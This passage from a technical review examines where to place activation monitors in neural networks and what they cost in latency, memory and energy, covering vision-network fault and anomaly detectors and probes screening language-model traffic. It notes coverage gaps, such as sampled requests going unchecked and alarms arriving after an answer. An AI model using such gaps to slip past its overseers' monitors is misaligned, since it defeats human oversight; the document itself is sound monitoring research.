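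*MM++* then joins the activations of the chosen layers into one list and calculates a single Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers. Suppose a feature in an early layer has a correlation of 0.9 with one in a late layer on normal images. If an anomaly raises the first by 1.5 standard deviations and lowers the second by the same amount, neither looks unusual alone. Their separate squared distances add up to 4.5, but the joint squared distance is 45. Detectors that score each layer separately, like the one from 2018, miss such mismatches.

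If the monitor scores each layer separately, detection also depends on how it combines the scores. Suppose there are four layers with independent Gaussian scores, and the monitor is allowed to raise false alarms on 1% of normal images. If an anomaly shifts one layer's score by four standard deviations, averaging the four scores detects it 37% of the time. Giving each layer its own, stricter threshold and raising an alarm when any layer exceeds it detects the anomaly 88% of the time. If the anomaly shifts all four scores by two standard deviations, averaging is better, at 95% compared with 61%. Most of the studies of layer combinations used averages or joined lists, so they may understate the value of an extra layer that reacts to only a few types of anomaly.

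Another option is to train the network so that its hidden layers are easier to monitor. Guglielmo and Masana added a training objective that pushes the energy scores of normal and OOD images apart in every convolutional layer. AUROC for far OOD images rose to 98.5%, compared with 90.4% for the best hidden layer of a normally trained network. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%, and the training requires OOD images. For several types of corruption, including most kinds of blur, detection was worse than with the normally trained network's output scores.

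For a convolutional classifier that may face both corrupted images and new objects, monitoring one early and one late layer is a reasonable starting point. Geissler and colleagues found a similar placement useful for hardware faults. The early layer has more values to read. In ResNet-50, monitoring the output of the first stage as well as the last increases the number of readings ninefold, from 100,352 to 903,168.

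## Measured cost of monitoring compared with inference

Reading nine times as many activations doesn't necessarily make a monitor nine times slower. The monitor has to read the activations, summarise them, move the result to the processor that runs the detector, and make a decision. The time this takes depends heavily on whether the monitor summarises the activations before moving them, and on how much it disturbs the network's computation.

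### Reading, summarising, moving and deciding

The example layer's 802,816 activations take up 3.2 MB in 32-bit form. Geissler and colleagues timed their quantile monitor on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card that can read its own memory at 936 GB/s, which is fast enough to read the layer in about 3.4 microseconds. The connection from the card to the computer's main processor carries about 32 GB/s, so sending the layer to the processor takes about 100 microseconds.

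If the card first adds up each feature map, only 256 numbers have to move. These are best-case transfer times for ResNet-50:

| What moves to the host | Size | Time at 32 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| All convolutional activations | 44.5 MB | 1,390 microseconds |
| The example layer | 3.2 MB | 100 microseconds |
| All 26,560 channel sums | 106 KB | 3.3 microseconds |
| The example layer's 256 channel sums | 1 KB | 0.03 microseconds |
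| The example layer's eleven quantiles | 44 bytes | 0.001 microseconds |

Each transfer also takes several microseconds to start, whatever its size. Sending 44 bytes therefore takes about as long as sending 1 KB, so shrinking such a small summary further saves almost no time.

The size of the detector matters much less than summing the data before moving it. A decision tree makes only a handful of comparisons. A detector like FACER's would need about 1.7 million weights for ResNet-50, which the card can read in about 7 microseconds. A much smaller detector would save most of that time, whereas summing first saves nearly 100 microseconds for the example layer and about 1.4 milliseconds for all the convolutional layers.

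Summarising a network's activations can take longer than deciding from the summary whether something is wrong. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a network that finds road users in laser scans. Computing its five statistics per channel, including two percentiles, takes less than 1 millisecond per scan on an RTX 5090 graphics card. The best detector then takes 0.159 milliseconds on a CPU, excluding the time to read, summarise and move the activations. Reading a third layer raised the detector's time to 0.174 milliseconds and lowered its AUROC from 70.4% to 69.2%.

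These times are absolute, so the relative overhead depends on how long the network takes to run. One millisecond is 1% of the running time of a network that takes 100 milliseconds, and 10% if the network takes 10. The monitor is fast, but it raises many false alarms. When it is set to catch 95% of the scans in which the network misses an object, it also flags 75.9% of the other scans.

### Timings of the quantile monitor

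Geissler and colleagues ran 100 random images in batches of ten and repeated this 100 times, using an Intel Core i9-12900K and an RTX 3090. The reduced monitor added 0.3–1.6% to the inference time of the object detectors, 10.7% to that of ResNet-50 and 53.8% to that of AlexNet.

They attribute the higher overhead of the two classifiers to their having fewer parameters. This can't be the full explanation, because AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, more than twice as many as ResNet-50. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in its last layers, which use each one only once per image, so it needs only about 0.7 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with 4.1 billion for ResNet-50 and tens of billions for YOLOv3. Short inference time is therefore a better explanation for the higher overhead than a small number of parameters.

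If a monitor always takes 0.2 milliseconds, its running time is 0.5% of a 40-millisecond inference, 10% of a 2-millisecond one and 50% of a 0.4-millisecond one. AlexNet's monitor also needs to read a larger share of its network's convolutional layers (three of five) than YOLOv3's does (two of 75).

Reading memory probably explains less than half of the overhead for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 takes about 230 microseconds per image even at the RTX 3090's peak speed of about 18 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, so its 10.7% overhead is at least 25 microseconds. Reading three layers the size of the example layer takes about 10 microseconds. The rest probably comes from computing quantiles, starting many small operations and running the software that manages them.

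Geissler and colleagues used a profiler that adds the computing time of the main processor to that of the graphics card. If both work at once, this sum is longer than the time a user waits for the result. A 10.7% increase in the sum may therefore delay the prediction by more or less than 10.7%.

### Quantiles and feature-map tracing

The same experiment included feature-map tracing, the approach used in FACER, which keeps every channel sum. Computing quantiles takes extra work but leaves far fewer numbers to store. For ResNet-50, the full quantile monitor stores 583 numbers instead of 26,560. Geissler and colleagues found that this made full quantile monitoring faster than tracing for every network except AlexNet. AlexNet's five convolutional layers have only 1,152 channels in total, so the reduction in storage was too small to offset the extra computation.

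On every network, the reduced monitor was more than 10% faster than tracing, and it saved up to about 10 milliseconds per image. The main reason is probably that reading fewer layers means starting fewer operations and storing fewer separate results. Transferring less data cannot explain most of the saving, because sending tens of thousands of sums at the connection's full speed takes only a few microseconds.

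### Operation counts and running time

A count of arithmetic steps leaves out this kind of work. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, timed ten image classifiers on a small computer with a four-core processor and found no correlation between operation counts and inference time. They also compared three tiny digit classifiers:

| Network | Operations | Inference time |
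|---|---|---|
| A, with large filters | 1,185,800 | 3.3 ms |
| B, with more layers of smaller filters | 616,616 | 4.0 ms |
| C, with each convolution split into two simpler ones | 125,440 | 6.0 ms |

Network C needed about a ninth of the operations of network A but took almost twice as long.

Much of the missing time went into handling arrays. In Xception, a larger classifier built from split convolutions, the convolutions themselves took only about half the time spent in the convolutional layers. Most of the rest went into selecting parts of arrays and allocating memory. In ResNet-50, the convolutions took 97% of the time in these layers. On a desktop processor, the convolutions' share in Xception rose to 93%, so this overhead was much worse on the small device.

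Summing every activation in a layer takes little arithmetic, but selecting a random tenth of the channels adds the kind of array handling that took so long in Xception. On a small device, reading the whole layer in order could therefore be faster than picking out a subset, and a designer can find out only by timing both.

### Copying activations in the background

Some monitors need the full activations on the host, perhaps because the detector uses their positions or engineers want to store them. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, which exports activations from language models while they run.

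Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes. If the hook copies activations to the host, the graphics card may have to wait for the copy. Ordinary hooks also prevent the card from replaying a recorded sequence of operations, a technique that avoids starting each operation separately. DMI-Lib avoids both delays:

1. When the network produces the chosen activations, the card copies them into a reserved part of its own memory. The network then continues without waiting for the host.
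2. The card writes a short record of where the copy is and marks it as ready.
3. A separate program thread on the host looks for these records. It moves the copies to the host in groups while the card computes the next layers.
4. Further threads label the activations with their layer and request, then store them. The card reuses the reserved memory for new copies.

For the example layer, copying within the card requires reading and writing 3.2 MB, which takes about 7 microseconds at the RTX 3090's full memory bandwidth. The 100-microsecond transfer to the host happens in the background.

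Yu and colleagues tested language models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor. On prepared batches of requests, with seven hooks per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% to the running time, compared with 34.0–59.8% for ordinary PyTorch hooks. When requests arrived at random times, as in an online service, DMI-Lib added about 6% on average.

In a separate test on a smaller model, removing the copy on the card raised the overhead from 1.4% to 21.6% when the model processed a prompt, and from 5.1% to 63.7% when it generated a token. Without the copy, about 95% or more of the overhead came from slower computation, so disturbing a well-optimised network can add more time than transferring the data.

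The connection still limits how much data can be exported. When Yu and colleagues exported data from 325 hooks, including very large attention tables, overhead rose to 575–726%. Reserving more memory only delayed the slowdown, because the card produced data faster than the connection could carry it. In another test, exporting data from only some of the requests reduced overhead from 692% to 56%, but left the other requests unmonitored.

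Exporting every activation from ResNet-50 takes 44.5 MB per image, so a 32 GB/s connection can carry the activations for about 720 images per second. A camera that takes ten images a second would use 1.4% of that connection. A server that processes thousands of images a second would have to summarise the activations first or export fewer layers.

Background copying also uses memory. Reserving 2 GB for the copies reduced the largest batch that fitted on the H100 from 124 requests to 116 in one configuration. Some hooks changed the model's output slightly in 16-bit arithmetic because storing an intermediate result prevented the software from merging neighbouring steps. A hook between a convolution and its ReLU might have a similar effect in a vision network.

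A monitor with low overhead can still raise an alarm late. DMI-Lib lets the network continue running before the host has received the activations, so a detector on the host may finish after the network has produced its answer. If the monitor has to block wrong answers, the system must wait for the detector, and the measured overhead should include that wait.

### Probes in deployed language models

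Companies that run large language models have published how much compute they use for probes, a related kind of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and often computes a single weighted sum of them. The published figures are useful only as a comparison, because language models are much larger than most vision networks and process a different kind of input.

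*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used to screen prompts and answers to its Claude models with separate language models, which added about 23% to the computation. A more robust classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt, used about 50% more computation than those models. Anthropic's latest system screens every exchange with a probe and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. This system uses less than a fortieth as much computation as the more robust classifier. Multiplying 23% by 1.5 and dividing by 40 gives about 0.9%, and *Exstill* (2026) reports a similar estimate from Anthropic of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

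The first stage of a two-stage monitor needs to use little compute because it runs on all traffic. In an earlier two-stage version without probes, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage model. Only about 10% of exchanges went on to the second stage, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the monitor's compute. The same would apply to a vision monitor that checks every image quickly and suspicious images thoroughly.

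Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Using the language model only when the probe was uncertain gave fewer errors than using it for every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Both ratios compare one monitor with another, so they don't measure how much monitoring adds to the cost of inference.

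Measured times can be much less favourable. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compares several probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It processed one prompt at a time and generated a single token:

| Setup | Average time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 26.4 ms | |
| With a probe that averages activations | 29.7 ms | 12% |
| With a probe that learns which layers and tokens to use | 30.9 ms | 17% |
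| With an attention-based probe | 40.3 ms | 52% |
| With a separate safety model | 88–123 ms | 234–366% |

The averaging probe has only about 3,000 weights but added 12% overhead, which is further evidence that detector size doesn't determine the overhead. These probes combine activations from every layer and many tokens. The percentages would probably be lower with longer answers, because the model would generate many tokens after a single check of the prompt.

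Simple probes can be faster. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that reading activations and applying a linear probe adds 0.35–0.69 milliseconds across six models. The paper describes this as less than 1% overhead, compared with 10–100 milliseconds to process a prompt. That is correct at the upper end of the range, but the smallest model's 0.38 milliseconds would be 3.8% of a 10-millisecond run.

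### Checking every q-th image

A monitor can also reduce its average overhead by checking only some images. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) gives a formula for checks during training that works equally well for inference. If a check takes time C and the network takes time T per image, checking every q-th image gives an average overhead of C / (qT).

A fault that affects only one image goes unnoticed if the monitor skips that image. With the fault equally likely on any image, the probability is 1 − 1/q, even if the monitor never misses a fault on the images it checks. For ResNet-50, with an overhead of 10.7% per checked image and ten images a second, the trade-off is:

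| Images checked | Average overhead | One-image faults missed | Longest wait before a lasting fault's first check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 10.7% | 0% | none |
| Every 2nd | 5.4% | 50% | 0.1 seconds |
| Every 10th | 1.1% | 90% | 0.9 seconds |
| Every 100th | 0.1% | 99% | 9.9 seconds |

Sampling therefore suits flipped weights and dirty lenses, which persist, but does little against flipped activations and isolated strange images. A fault that lasts for d consecutive images goes unchecked with probability 1 − d/q if d is less than q, and is checked at least once otherwise. If a fault recurs regularly, such as a flickering lamp, checking at fixed intervals could miss it every time. Checking each image at random with probability 1/q avoids this and takes the same average amount of computation, but sets no upper limit on the wait between checks.

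Even lasting faults may take several checks to detect. Sateesan and Dushku allow twelve checks to catch their hardest weight fault. These take about one second if the monitor checks every image, but nearly 12 seconds if it checks only every tenth. Checking every tenth image also makes false alarms about ten times rarer.

The average added time falls by a factor of q only if skipped images add no time. If hooks stay in place and prevent the network from using its fastest operations, even images the monitor doesn't check take longer. Sampling also leaves the longest delay unchanged, because a checked image still takes the full additional time. In a car that has to respond within a fixed time, this delay may matter more than the average.

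### What a fair overhead figure includes

To measure overhead fairly, engineers need to time the same network on the same hardware with and without the complete monitor. Published figures often omit part of this comparison. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports almost no overhead for a probe, but the figure covers only a single weighted sum. The paper calls it a lower bound and states that the hook, the memory for stored activations and the transfer were not measured. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) counts arithmetic operations and assumes that the activations are available without extra computation. *RangeAD* (2026), which checks whether each neuron's activation is within its normal range, excludes the network's own inference from its timings because the network would run anyway. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but it doesn't give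 overhead as a percentage of inference time.

Latency should cover the time until both the prediction and the monitor's decision are ready. A separate figure should cover the slowest 1% of images, because occasional long waits for a transfer may have little effect on the average.

The batch size also needs to match the intended use. Geissler and colleagues processed ten images at a time, which spreads the start-up time of each operation over ten images. A camera that takes ten images a second would need 0.9 seconds to collect such a batch, so a car would normally process each image individually. The overhead could then be higher or lower, because the monitor's and the network's operations would both take longer per image.

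Memory use should include activations that a monitor stores for later. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), capturing one layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters added no measurable delay for a single input and 0.067% for a batch of eight. The captured activations took up 4–41 MiB, depending on text length. The measured delays exclude running the probe and moving the activations. Moving 41 MiB at 32 GB/s would add 1.3 milliseconds, about 5% of the 26 milliseconds the model needs for one input.

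Energy matters most for devices that run on batteries. Sateesan and Dushku estimate that their monitor's chip uses 151 milliwatts, and its decision takes about 15 nanoseconds. The decision alone therefore uses about 2 nanojoules per image. If the camera takes ten images a second and the chip stays on between them, the chip uses about 15 millijoules per image, nearly seven million times as much. Neither figure includes the energy for computing the eight numbers that the monitor checks.
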